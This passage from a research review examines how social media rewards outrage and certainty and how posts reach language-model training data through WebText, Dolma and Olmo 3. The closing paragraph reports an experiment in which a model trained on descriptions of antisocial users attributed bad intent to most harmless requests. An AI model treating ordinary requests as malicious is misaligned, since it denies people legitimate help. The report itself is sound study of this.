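The first-round odds show what people had learned from the feed alone, before they received any likes, and the multipliers show what they then learned from likes. In the first experiment, a multiplier of 1.10 would raise the share of people choosing outrage after a neutral feed from about 37 per cent in the first round to about 90 per cent in the last. After an outraged feed, the share would rise from about 83 to 94 per cent. These are rough calculations from the published ratios, but they show that feedback had less effect after an outraged feed because most people were already choosing outrage in the first round.

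Unlike the tweet histories, the experiments show cause and effect, because the researchers decided who saw which feed and which tweets earned likes. They also show that people will learn to express calm as readily as outrage when calm is rewarded. People on a real platform should therefore learn outrage from likes only where their audience rewards it, and the evidence on moral-emotional words suggests that audiences' responses vary a good deal by topic. The same reasoning would apply to confident wording, but none of these studies measured certainty.

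The artificial setting probably made learning easier than it is on Twitter. Participants were told to learn what the network liked and could earn money by doing so. They had no reputation at stake, and they chose from tweets that other people had written. The experiments are good evidence that people can learn outrage from likes and from a feed, but the 2 to 3 per cent figure from the tweet histories is the better guide to how much a day's likes matter in practice.

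### Readers see more outrage than authors report

People who have learned to write furious posts can write them without being furious. Brady and colleagues suggested in 2021 that people might therefore keep posting outrage long after they stop feeling it, and that their readers might overestimate how angry people are.

*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes three field studies on Twitter. The researchers used a classifier to find new tweets about American politics, with and without outrage, and sent the tweeters a direct message. They asked those who agreed to take part how outraged and how happy they had felt when writing. According to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), the tweeters answered within 15 minutes of posting, before they had much time to forget or reinterpret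 the feeling.

Other people then read the tweets and judged how the authors had felt. *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (Dolan, 2023) reports 333 authors and 650 politically partisan observers, each of whom judged 30 tweets. The topics included Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court and the 2020 presidential election.

Observers inferred more outrage than the writers reported. They did not overestimate happiness in the same way, so they were not simply rating every emotion too high. People who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more. Brady told Dolan that these people probably encounter more of the very outraged users and come to expect outrage from everyone.

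The gap has at least two possible explanations. Authors may write more angrily than they feel, or observers may read too much into the words. Brady said the first data suggest that authors' exaggeration can't explain the whole gap, but that the study's design couldn't properly separate the two explanations. The authors' reports are also imperfect, because people who reply to a researcher's message may be calmer than those who ignore it, and some may be reluctant to admit how angry they were.

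Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, re-ran the analysis and found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the three field studies. The reported effects remained after he corrected the error. A calculation mistake is therefore unlikely to explain them, although the re-analysis did not test new people.

Misreading individual tweets also affects what people believe about the whole group. Brady and colleagues showed participants artificial newsfeeds, some with more of the tweets whose outrage observers had overestimated. Participants who saw more of these tweets thought the network as a whole was more outraged and more hostile to the other party, and they rated new outraged tweets as more socially appropriate.

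Goldenberg and Willer, in *Amplification of emotion on social media*, describe three layers of amplification: people express more emotion than they feel, readers infer even more than was expressed, and readers then overestimate the emotion of the whole group. They expect this to lead people to express more emotion in turn, because people tend to match the emotion they see around them. The 2021 experiments support this expectation, since a feed of outraged posts was enough to make most participants choose outrage first. But no study followed the same people from misreading a feed to writing angrier posts that others then misread.

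### What ranking adds

In the cases so far, researchers or the user's own contacts supplied the posts in the feed. But on most platforms, software chooses the order of posts. The order affects what people see as normal and how many likes each author can get, because nobody can like a post that the software never shows them.

In April 2023, Twitter's software ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. It treated all of these as signs of interest. A user who spends two minutes on an infuriating post may get more posts like it, whether or not she wants them.

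*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what this kind of ranking showed people with what they would otherwise have seen. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. This second list, the chronological timeline, shows what people get from choosing whom to follow, without further ranking.

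Each participant then answered questions about the tweets from both timelines, mixed in random order so that the order didn't reveal which timeline a tweet came from. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the exact wording in the preprint, which has the same title. For example, participants rated how angry each tweet's author was on a five-point scale from "Not at all" to "Extremely". They also answered "No", "Indifferent" or "Yes" when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of timelines. On average, the two timelines in a pair shared 2.35 of their ten tweets.

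| Ranked timeline compared with chronological | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
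| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The standard deviation here measures how much the average scores of chronological timelines vary between users. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make an average chronological timeline angrier than about 68 per cent of chronological timelines. It does not mean that the timeline would contain 47 per cent more angry tweets.

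Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Yet earlier tests inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. At least in politics, the tweets that hold people's attention evidently differ from the ones they say they want.

People may tell researchers that they dislike angry tweets because it sounds better, and economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than surveys. Milli and colleagues provide some evidence on whether this explains the answers people give. They built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that the person had rated. It was less angry and less hostile than the ranked timeline, but most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the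 other side stayed about as common. People who only wanted to give respectable answers would presumably have rejected both kinds of attack.

So a platform that showed people what they say they want would show them less anger, but it might not make them fairer to their opponents. The third timeline was a limited test of this because it drew on only 20 tweets, and about half of those came from the engagement ranking.

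The measures in this audit also cover more than moral outrage. A tweet can be angry without condemning a moral violation, as when someone complains about a late train. The ratings of authors' anger came from readers, who tend to overestimate outrage. This would inflate the scores of both timelines, so it should affect the difference between them less than the scores themselves. The researchers got broadly similar results when they had the language model GPT-4 label the text instead.

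The audit covers two weeks on one platform, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also leaves out slow effects. If years of ranking had already taught people to write angrier tweets, those tweets would appear in the chronological timeline too, and the comparison would understate ranking's effect. However, Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on how much people disliked the other party. But those experiments measured attitudes, which can stay the same while the tone of a person's posts changes.

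### What an archive of posts contains

If someone uses an archive of every public post on a platform as a record of how people feel, ranking affects that record only indirectly, by changing which posts get likes and therefore what people write next.

A bigger distortion may come from who posts. *Morality in the anthropocene* (Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel, 2024) cites a finding that 10 per cent of users produce 97 per cent of the political posts on Twitter. That is nearly 300 times as many posts per person as the other 90 per cent write. The most active users also tend to have the most extreme views.

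In an example with invented numbers, half of the heavy users' political posts express outrage, and a tenth of everyone else's do. About 49 per cent of the posts in the archive then express outrage. If we instead give every user equal weight, the average is 14 per cent, and this difference arises without anyone exaggerating.

Heavy users may also be the hardest to influence by changing the rewards. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* treats posting as a mixture of reward learning and habit. When the model was tested on 2,696 Twitter users, the more frequent posters showed more signs of habit. Their tone could therefore persist after the likes that first encouraged it stop, although the study examined posting in general, not outrage.

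An archive of posts thus overstates how much outrage people feel. Extreme users write most of the political text, likes encourage some of them to express more outrage, and some authors probably sound angrier than they are. But part of the gap between authors and observers may come from observers misreading posts, which affects any attempt to measure outrage in the archive. Brady and colleagues trained their classifier on the judgements of people reading tweets, so it counts posts that look outraged to a reader.

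None of these studies measured the size of the over-representation. To do so, researchers would have to ask a representative sample of users, including those who rarely post, how they felt about a set of events, and compare their answers with the archived text about those events.

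## Whether confident wording is rewarded on social media

None of the studies of outrage measured how certain a post sounds, so they do not show whether readers reward certainty. Readers might reward it because people often take confidence as a sign that a speaker knows the subject, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. But they might instead reward an admission of doubt, which they may take as a sign of honesty.

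### Where hedging costs attention

Some of the evidence that confident wording is rewarded comes from advertising. Pezzuti, Leonhardt and Warren (2021), in *Certainty in Language Increases Consumer Engagement on Social Media*, found that companies' posts on Facebook and Twitter got more likes, comments and shares when they included words such as "always", "everything" and "forever". In two experiments, confident wording made a brand seem more powerful, and people engaged more with brands that seemed powerful. These posts don't make moral judgments, though, and a stranger who confidently condemns an animal shelter may not seem more powerful as a result.

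Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, analysed about 2.2 million tweets that reported research findings. They used a language model trained on hand-labelled scientific findings to score each tweet's uncertainty from 1 to 7. On a test set of 100 tweets, the scores had only a moderate correlation (0.42) with people's ratings, even though the team had picked the tweets with the most extreme scores, which tends to raise the correlation.

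Many users had posted several such tweets, so the team could compare each tweet with others by the same person, which rules out differences in fame or profession as an explanation. A tweet one standard deviation more uncertain than its author's average got about 4 per cent fewer retweets, while one standard deviation more moral-emotional language brought only 1.6 per cent more. Uncertainty and moral-emotional language were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), so the tweets about science that sounded surer did not tend to sound more outraged.

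Stavrova and colleagues then ran an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote a certain and an uncertain version of each of ten tweets. In one pair, a probiotic either "significantly enhances" the absorption of amino acids or "might potentially enhance" it. Each of 292 participants read five certain and five uncertain messages. They were 0.27 points less willing to share the uncertain ones and trusted them 0.47 points less, on a seven-point scale. None of the messages contained moral-emotional words, so moral emotion can't explain the difference. But the certain version also reports a stronger finding, which may have made people more willing to share it. And because participants saw no neutral version, the experiment can't show whether certain wording increased sharing and trust or uncertain wording reduced them.

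In *Expressions of Doubt in Online News Discussions*, Evans, Stavrova and colleagues (2021) used LIWC to count tentative words such as "maybe" and words expressing certainty such as "always" in 1.4 million comments on the *New York Times* website, and compared the counts with how many readers had recommended each comment. Comments with one standard deviation more tentative words had about 7 per cent fewer recommendations, while those with one standard deviation more certainty words had only about 2 per cent more. Readers seem to penalise hedges more than they reward emphasis. If that carries over to moral judgements, changing "was probably wrong" to "was wrong" would help the calm verdict on the shelter dog, but adding "always" or "never" would help little.

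Doubt went with a smaller drop in recommendations under political and opinion articles than under other articles. One standard deviation more doubt, on a score that combines both word lists, went with 5.4 per cent fewer recommendations under the first group and 7.5 per cent fewer under the second. Of these data, the political comments are the closest to moral argument, although a comment about tariffs can be political without judging anyone. The score also treats doubt about somebody else's motives the same as doubt about one's own opinion, although people who doubt another person's motives may be quite sure of themselves.

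Certainty may also affect how angry a conversation becomes. For each standard deviation increase in the doubt a comment expressed, replies contained about 6 per cent fewer angry words, though about 5 per cent more anxious ones. A calm but absolute judgement could therefore provoke anger in other people. However, this is a correlation, and some subjects may make people both more certain and angrier.

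### Where uncertain posts do better

By contrast, two studies of X found that posts with uncertain wording got more engagement on average. *Linguistic Uncertainty and Engagement in Arabic-Language X (formerly Twitter) Discourse* (Soufan, 2026) analysed 16,695 posts about Lebanon from a five-week period of heated political and economic discussion. *Linguistic Uncertainty and Reply Engagement on X* (Soufan, 2026) repeated the analysis on 2,258 English posts from three days in April 2026. Both studies classed a post as uncertain if it contained at least one marker from a list, which included hedges, questions and signs of rumour such as "sources say". The table shows the average differences in engagement.

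| Posts about | Number of posts | Replies | Reposts | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon (Arabic) | 16,695 | +82% | +65% | +47% |
| US Federal Reserve policy | 629 | +122% | +30% | +96% |
| Inflation | 934 | +22% | +62% | +20% |
| US politics | 695 | +132% | +20% | +10% |
| All English posts | 2,258 | +82% | +13% | +3% |

(The last figure for likes is lower than for any single topic because posts about the Federal Reserve, which get few likes, were uncertain more often than posts about politics, which get many.)

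These are raw averages, and a few very popular posts can shift them a lot. When Soufan controlled for features such as length and links, and used logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme counts, the English posts' advantage in replies fell from 82 to about 13 per cent, and their advantage in total engagement was no longer statistically significant. For the Arabic posts, total engagement remained about 25 per cent higher. Neither analysis controlled for the author's follower count, so a few well-known journalists who ask a lot of questions could account for part of the result.

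Soufan explains these results by saying that uncertainty invites people to join in. If so, they could differ from the other results because of the kind of reaction measured, since a reply may be an answer or a correction, while a share or a recommendation more often signals approval. Replies increased the most in the majority of the comparisons, but for inflation the largest increase was in reposts. The difference between kinds of reaction also doesn't explain why uncertain Arabic posts received 65 per cent more reposts, or why brand posts that sounded certain received more comments.

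The subject probably matters too. People may want a result when they read about a study but want to hear what others know when they follow a crisis. Evans, Stavrova and Rosenbusch found in *Expressions of doubt and trust in online user reviews* that readers of 5.9 million reviews on Yelp, a site for rating local businesses, considered reviews that expressed doubt more useful. This may be because readers suspect that unreservedly glowing reviews are fake. But subject alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because doubt was associated with fewer recommendations for political comments in the *New York Times* and with more engagement for posts about US politics on X.

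A difference in measurement may explain more. Soufan's lists count questions and rumours as uncertainty, along with hedges. A native speaker checked 200 of the Arabic posts and found that only 47 per cent of those the program had labelled uncertain actually expressed uncertainty. Nobody checked the English labels in this way. Soufan argues that such errors make the difference look smaller than it is. That would hold if the mislabelled posts were otherwise ordinary, but many were news updates, which may attract engagement for other reasons.

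Question marks are an especially misleading sign of uncertainty in moral arguments. Somebody who writes "How can anyone defend killing this dog?" is not expressing doubt, but the post would count as uncertain. To find out whether the studies really disagree, researchers would need to separate hedged statements from questions, and sincere questions from rhetorical ones.

### Dogmatic comments on Reddit

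*Identifying Dogmatism in Social Media* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) also discusses rhetorical questions, and reports that question words were slightly more common in dogmatic comments than in others. Dogmatism means presenting opinions as beyond dispute, without regard for contrary evidence or other people's views. It is close to moralized certainty, but people can also be dogmatic about non-moral subjects, such as computers.

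Fast and Horvitz had three paid workers rate each of 5,000 Reddit comments. The workers imagined holding a well-informed but different opinion, and judged whether the commenter would discuss it constructively with them. A score of 1 meant the commenter might change their mind, and a 5 meant they would probably ignore or insult anyone who disagreed. The workers' agreement was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much better on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of the comments (0.69), but no better than chance on the half in between. Fast and Horvitz therefore trained their program only on the two extreme quarters.

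In the paper's example, the sentence "I think the reviewers are wrong in this instance" becomes more dogmatic as the writer removes "I think", then removes "in this instance", then adds "always". In the rated comments, words of certainty were more common among the dogmatic ones, with an odds ratio of 1.33 or 1.52 (the paper gives both), where 1 would mean no difference. Tentative words were less common, at 0.88. But the ratio was 2.18 for "you" and 3.80 for swearing, so the comments that workers found dogmatic differed from the others more in hostility than in certainty.

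That is partly because the rating scale mentions insults in its top category. The furious post about the shelter would probably score a 5, while the calm but equally certain verdict might score a 4 or even a 3. But dogmatism involves more than anger. When Fast and Horvitz gave a program only counts of positive and negative emotional words, it ranked a dogmatic comment above a non-dogmatic one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent when it had all the words and linguistic signals.

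Fast and Horvitz then ran the full program on millions of other comments. Communities about politics and religion were among the most dogmatic, and those about hobbies such as photography and home brewing were among the least. To see whether dogmatism spreads, they examined 600,000 exchanges in which one person commented, another replied and the first answered. The more dogmatic the reply, the more dogmatic the answer tended to be, even after they controlled for the first person's opening comment.

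Fast and Horvitz call this a vicious cycle, but their analysis covers only the next message in the same conversation. It doesn't show that people who read dogmatic comments write more of them a week later. Someone who answers an insult with an insult would produce the same pattern without becoming any surer of their opinion. Fast and Horvitz also didn't examine whether dogmatic comments received more votes.

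### Certainty in everyday moral verdicts

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring moralized certainty. It uses 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters label their verdicts and usually give reasons. The researchers deliberately chose many dilemmas that had divided the community, so the collection is not representative of what people post there.

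GPT-3.5 rated the certainty of each comment on a four-point scale:

- **1:** the commenter can't decide between verdicts.
- **2:** the commenter leans towards one verdict but says that another is possible.
- **3:** the commenter gives one verdict in a mild tone, or with some sympathy for the other side.
- **4:** the commenter gives one verdict with confidence.

Only comments rated 4 counted as certain. The ratings agreed well with those of human experts (0.78). A flat verdict can count as certain on this scale, whereas a list of words such as "always" would miss it. But GPT-3.5's instructions also listed "strongly emotional words" such as "WTF" as a sign of the highest certainty, so the measure partly mixes certainty with outrage.

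The majority was usually the more certain side when fewer than about 30 per cent of commenters disagreed with it, but either side could be more certain when opinion was closer to evenly split. In one dispute, 54 per cent of commenters blamed the person who had posted, but only 39 per cent of their comments were certain, compared with 90 per cent on the other side.

Chen and colleagues also tested how people respond to other people's certainty. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas twice. Between the two rounds, some participants saw how the Reddit verdicts were split between the two sides, the share of comments on each side that expressed certainty, or both, while a control group did an unrelated task. In the control group, 5.3 per cent of judgements weakened, meaning that the participant changed their verdict or became less confident. Among those who saw only how certain each side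 was, 10.6 per cent did.

In that group, participants weakened their judgements 18.5 per cent of the time when their own side was less certain than the other, and 5.3 per cent of the time otherwise. When they could also see how many people agreed with them, the opposing side's certainty no longer had a clear effect of its own, but they still weakened their judgements less often when their own side was more certain. So people may use the confidence of those who agree with them mainly as reassurance. If they then write more confidently, certainty could spread without any likes, but the experiment didn't test what participants would write.

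Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of votes, partly because votes tend to concentrate on the majority's verdict. Their data therefore can't show whether a confidently worded comment earns more votes than a hedged one that reaches the same verdict.

### Whether moral certainty is over-represented

The evidence that social media overstates outrage is better than the evidence that it overstates moral certainty. Researchers have asked people who posted tweets how outraged they felt, but none of the studies of certainty asked people how sure they were of what they wrote. Someone who writes "that was wrong" may be completely sure, or may have left out "probably" to save space.

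The penalty for hedging could make moral posts sound more certain over time, but the evidence for this is indirect. The penalty is modest even in political comments, and it would change what people write only if they noticed it and dropped their hedges. The experiments in which people learned from likes to express outrage did not test whether people also learn to hedge less.

Who chooses to post may matter more than what readers reward. Fast and Horvitz found that people who posted more often on Reddit were more dogmatic on average, although the four posting habits they measured, including frequency, explained only about a tenth of the differences between users. People who can't decide about a dilemma also have less reason to comment on it. In the larger collection from which Chen and colleagues took their dilemmas, only about 4.5 per cent of more than seven million labels were requests for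 more information rather than verdicts. This self-selection would fill an archive with confident judgements even if readers never rewarded them.

Researchers could test directly whether confident wording is rewarded on r/AmItheAsshole by comparing the votes for hedged and unhedged comments that reach the same verdict at about the same time, leaving out the angry ones. They could also ask a sample of readers, including those who never comment, how sure they are about the same dilemmas. If the readers who never comment were much less sure than the comments sound, that would suggest that the archive overstates moral certainty, and the vote comparison would help show whether rewards contribute to this.

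## How social media text gets into training data

Social media text can reach a language model directly, when a developer trains it on posts copied from a platform. Social media can also influence training indirectly. Some developers have collected web pages that Reddit users voted for, or used popular Reddit answers to train a filter to recognize good text. The difference matters for moral tone because a model learns from the text it is trained on, not from the votes that helped select that text.

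### Pages that Reddit users voted for

OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) explain in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that OpenAI collected the text of pages whose links had received at least three upvotes on Reddit. If somebody had posted a news report about the shelter dog there under the title "Disgusting", WebText could have included the report, but not the Reddit title or comments.

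The original WebText is unavailable, so Gururangan and colleagues examined a public recreation, OpenWebText. Its most common sources were news organisations such as the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, and 1 per cent of the sites supplied 75 per cent of the documents. Most of this text is probably formal. Reddit votes could still favour upsetting subjects, and the paper cites research that viral media tend to provoke awe, anger or anxiety. But a calmly written report can still anger readers, so a model could learn a lot about scandals from such pages without learning an outraged tone.

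*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a much larger model whose training data also drew on Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages. Much of that archive is spam, menus and repeated notices, so OpenAI filtered it with a classifier. The classifier learned to distinguish text assumed to be good (books, Wikipedia and pages like those in WebText) from random web pages, then scored every page. A Reddit vote for a BBC article could therefore help an unrelated page get into the training data if the two used similar words.

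Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on opinion pieces from American high-school newspapers. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food when the other measured features were the same. Doubling a piece's length raised its score by 9 points, while using words like "I" and "you" lowered it by 5.

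The effect of these preferences on moral tone is hard to predict. Extra political text may bring more outrage. The penalty for "you" could remove some dogmatic text, since Fast and Horvitz found that word more often in dogmatic Reddit comments. But the penalty for "I" could remove hedges such as "I think". Gururangan and colleagues did not measure outrage or certainty.

### Reddit posts in Dolma

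The best-documented example of direct use is Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. It includes about 377 million Reddit posts and comments, written between December 2005 and March 2023. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe how they prepared them:

1. They split up each thread, so that every opening post and every comment became a separate document.
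2. They removed comments shorter than 500 characters, opening posts shorter than 400, and anything longer than 40,000.
3. They removed comments with fewer than three votes, counting upvotes minus downvotes.
4. They removed posts that the author had deleted, that moderators had taken down or that the author had marked as adult, along with everything from 26,123 banned or adult communities.
5. They used classifiers to find and remove hateful and sexual content.
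6. They removed duplicates, including "copypasta", text that people paste again and again as a joke.

They split up the threads because small models trained on separate posts did better on standard tests than models trained on whole conversations. As a result, a model may read a verdict on the shelter without the story that prompted it.

The hate filter was fairly lenient. Soldaini and colleagues chose a setting that removed only 5.5 to 7.3 per cent of the text from web pages. A stricter setting generally gave better test results, but it would have removed 29 to 35 per cent, and they wanted to keep enough text. They applied the same content filtering to Reddit. A good deal of moral outrage would probably pass, since people can condemn someone furiously without using hate speech.

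Reddit supplied 89 billion of Dolma's 3,059 billion tokens, or 2.9 per cent, though the Dolma paper elsewhere gives 80 billion. That share is small, but it amounts to about 72 billion words. If a fifth of those words came from posts expressing outrage, a figure chosen only for illustration, such posts would contribute about 14 billion words, or about 0.6 per cent of Dolma's text.

### Whether the vote filter removes outrage

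Soldaini and colleagues give two reasons for removing comments with few votes. Such comments are more likely to be buried deep in a thread and more likely to lead to emotionally charged discussion. They cite Davis and Graham (2021) for the second reason. If that is right, the filter should make the data calmer.

But a calm comment can lead to an emotional discussion. For example, the verdict that "nothing can justify the decision" could start a fight among shelter workers. Brady and colleagues found that likes and shares on Twitter can reward outrage and teach people to express more of it. If Reddit votes work the same way, requiring a minimum score would keep some of the angriest comments.

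However, a Twitter like count shows only approval, while a Reddit score also falls when people disapprove. If someone posts a long, furious condemnation of the shelter in a forum for dog rescuers, and 90 readers vote for it and 10 against, it scores 80 and stays in the data. In a forum for shelter staff, the votes might be reversed, and the filter would remove the same comment for scoring −80. The filter may therefore remove disagreement with each community more reliably than it removes anger, and leave in the outrage that a community shares.

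The same could happen with certainty. A community may upvote confident statements of what it already believes and downvote confident statements of the opposite.

It is unclear which effect is larger on Reddit. Soldaini and colleagues support the vote threshold with citations, and the experiment they describe on how to process Reddit compares thread formats. The Reddit studies of dogmatism and everyday moral verdicts didn't test whether tone affects votes. Researchers could compare comments of similar length, posted in the same thread at about the same time, to see whether outraged ones reach three votes more or less often than the others.

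Even if outraged comments pass the vote filter at a clearly different rate from other comments, the effect on the data might be modest. Suppose a fifth of long comments express outrage and half of the others pass the filter. If 60 per cent of the outraged comments pass, outrage rises from 20 to about 23 per cent of the comments kept. If only 40 per cent pass, it falls to about 17 per cent.

### Short posts disappear

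The minimum length has a more certain effect than the vote threshold. The furious post about the shelter has 119 characters, the calm verdict 162 and the hedged judgement 214, so Dolma's filter would remove all three if they were Reddit comments, however many votes they received.

The main evidence for moral contagion comes from tweets, which were limited to 140 characters for years and later to 280, too short to pass a 400-character minimum. So even if moral-emotional words make tweets spread, we can infer little from that about the long Reddit comments that remain in Dolma. Someone scrolling past a one-line post has little but its tone to react to, but may vote on the argument of a four-paragraph comment after reading it all.

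A length filter could also change how certain the remaining text sounds. The hedged judgement is the longest of the three because it also presents the other side, so a minimum length might favour balanced comments. It might instead favour people who feel strongly enough to write at length. Dolma's documentation doesn't show which of these happens.

### Popular answers as a model of good text

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) looked for better ways to filter Common Crawl. They trained models the same way on differently filtered text, so they could attribute differences in the results to the data. The best filter they found was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words.

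Li and colleagues trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web text, and the rest were examples of the kind of text they wanted. These examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of requests and answers largely written by language models, and from high-scoring posts on r/explainlikeimfive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers then used the classifier to score web pages and kept the top 10 per cent.

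A model trained on those pages scored 41.0 on a set of 22 language tasks, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect. The score was 37.5 with examples like those OpenAI used for GPT-3, 35.7 with examples from Wikipedia, and 34.7 with examples from OpenWebText2, a later collection similar to WebText.

Here Reddit votes select clear explanations, and people presumably upvote explanations for different reasons than they upvote condemnations. A classifier trained on these explanations will probably give rants low scores. It might filter out less certainty, because someone who wants a simple explanation may prefer one with few qualifications. If so, the filter would reduce outrage but leave certainty unchanged or even increase it. Li and colleagues chose their filter for its results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which measure neither outrage nor certainty. Their data are public,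 so researchers could check by comparing the hedging and outrage in pages just above and just below the filter's cutoff.

### From Dolma to Olmo 3

Ai2's later models rely on this kind of filter and no longer use Reddit as a separate source in pretraining. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Ai2 took OLMo 2's web pages from Li and colleagues' selection and added academic papers, mathematics, code and encyclopedia articles. For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 built a new collection of 5.93 trillion tokens, Dolma 3 Mix.

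| Share of tokens | Dolma | Dolma 3 Mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, including mathematics pages | 81.0% | 78.7% |
| Academic papers and documents | 2.3% | 14.4% |
| Code | 13.4% | 6.9% |
| Reddit | 2.9% | None as a separate source |
| Books | 0.2% | None as a separate source |
| Encyclopedias and Wikibooks | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Ai2 drew Dolma 3 Mix from a larger collection, *Dolma 3 Pool*, which has no separate social media source either. The mix is still in use, and *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of an alternative kind of language model, used it for training.

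Olmo 3 may still have trained on other social media text, because web pages can include forum threads, comment sections and news stories that quote tweets. The table therefore gives an upper limit only on the social media text that Ai2 added deliberately.

The Olmo team processed the web pages in several steps that could affect their tone. Rules for length, repetition, spam and other problems removed about 85 per cent of the initial 252.6 billion documents. One rule removed documents with fewer than five sentences, which would exclude any of the three shelter posts that stood alone on a page. A short post could still get in as part of a long thread.

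The team then removed copies and near-copies. If thousands of sites reprinted a viral rant, about one copy would remain. Olmo 3 does repeat some documents, but a classifier chooses them.

Before using that classifier, the team sorted the pages into 24 topics, including politics, religion and social life. They trained small models on different mixtures of these topics and chose proportions that led to good results on question answering, mathematics and code. This greatly increased the share of science and software pages, leaving a smaller share for the other topics combined. If outrage is more common in pages about politics than in software manuals, the new mixture may have reduced the amount of outrage in the training data without any filter for tone.

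Within each topic, the classifier scored pages by their similarity to a set of good examples, which again included OpenHermes 2.5 and answers from r/explainlikeimfive, and now also two collections of chatbot conversations. The team discarded the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of each topic and repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. Because the team ranked each topic's pages separately, a preference for political pages, like the one in GPT-3's filter, could not increase the share of politics, but a preference for a certain style could still affect every topic. A political page that sounds like a helpful chatbot might appear seven times, while an angry one might not appear at all. A model could then pick up its moral tone from earlier chatbots as well as from people.

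The team used Reddit again in mid-training. They took posts and replies from communities on academic subjects and had the language model GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as multiple-choice questions. These questions make up 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens in that stage, and are about a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. Rewriting probably removes most of the anger. It may also remove doubt, because a multiple-choice question usually has one correct answer, even if the person on Reddit wrote "I think it's probably this one". Since the questions are about academic subjects, any effect on moral judgements would be indirect.

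### What developers disclosed in 2026

The open collections show what developers can do with social media text, but the most widely used chatbots come from companies that don't publish their training data. Some of these companies publish summaries of the data for models they offer in the European Union. Two that own large platforms confirm in their summaries that they train on posts.

The *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from SpacexAI (formerly xAI), lists posts from X among the training text, along with scientific writing, legal documents and code. The company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "filtered for quality and safety", and excluded posts by X users who had opted out. The summary also covers Grok 4.6, a further-trained version of the same model.

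Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark lists publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts as training data and puts the total text at more than 10 trillion tokens. Meta describes its processing as "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" but doesn't explain what it summarised or who rated what. If Meta summarised posts before training on them, much of their original tone could be gone.

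Neither company gives the share of tokens that came from posts, or mentions filtering by tone. On a separate page about its training data, Meta writes that labels on the data "might show things like sentiment". It doesn't say whether it uses those labels to remove or keep angry posts, or for something else. Neither summary mentions whether likes or shares affect which posts the company uses.

SpacexAI's disclosure doesn't give the shares, so it is compatible with X posts being either a small or a large part of the training data. If they were 1 per cent of 10 trillion tokens, they would come to 100 billion tokens, slightly more than Reddit's part of Dolma. At 30 per cent, they would come to three trillion, about as much as the whole of Dolma.

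Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Grok or Muse Spark learned from more social media text, or whether either company removed the outrage before training. If Grok sounds combative or Muse Spark sounds calm, they still can't tell what the posts contributed, because later training and system prompts also affect tone. Knowing how much of each model's training data came from social media would narrow the possibilities, but showing that posts changed a model's tone would require training otherwise identical models with and without them.

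## Experiments that train models on social media text

The cleanest test of whether models inherit a tone would be to train copies of one model on posts that differ only in tone. Researchers could write every post in four versions (outraged and certain, outraged and hedged, calm and certain, calm and hedged), train one copy on each version, and ask all four the same polite question about the shelter dog. No published study appears to have done this or otherwise directly varied the amount of moral-emotional language in training text.

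It is practical to train copies of a model on different text and compare them. *Social Priors* (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model, using four matched collections of generated news articles, forum threads and other documents. The collections differed in how they described people who use AI. Models trained on descriptions of antisocial users attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, while the others did so for at most 2 per cent. All four collections came from the same 1,625 scenarios, so the difference very probably comes from the descriptions. Blame is one part of outrage, so the result suggests that models might inherit outrage from social media text, but none of the text in this experiment came from social media.

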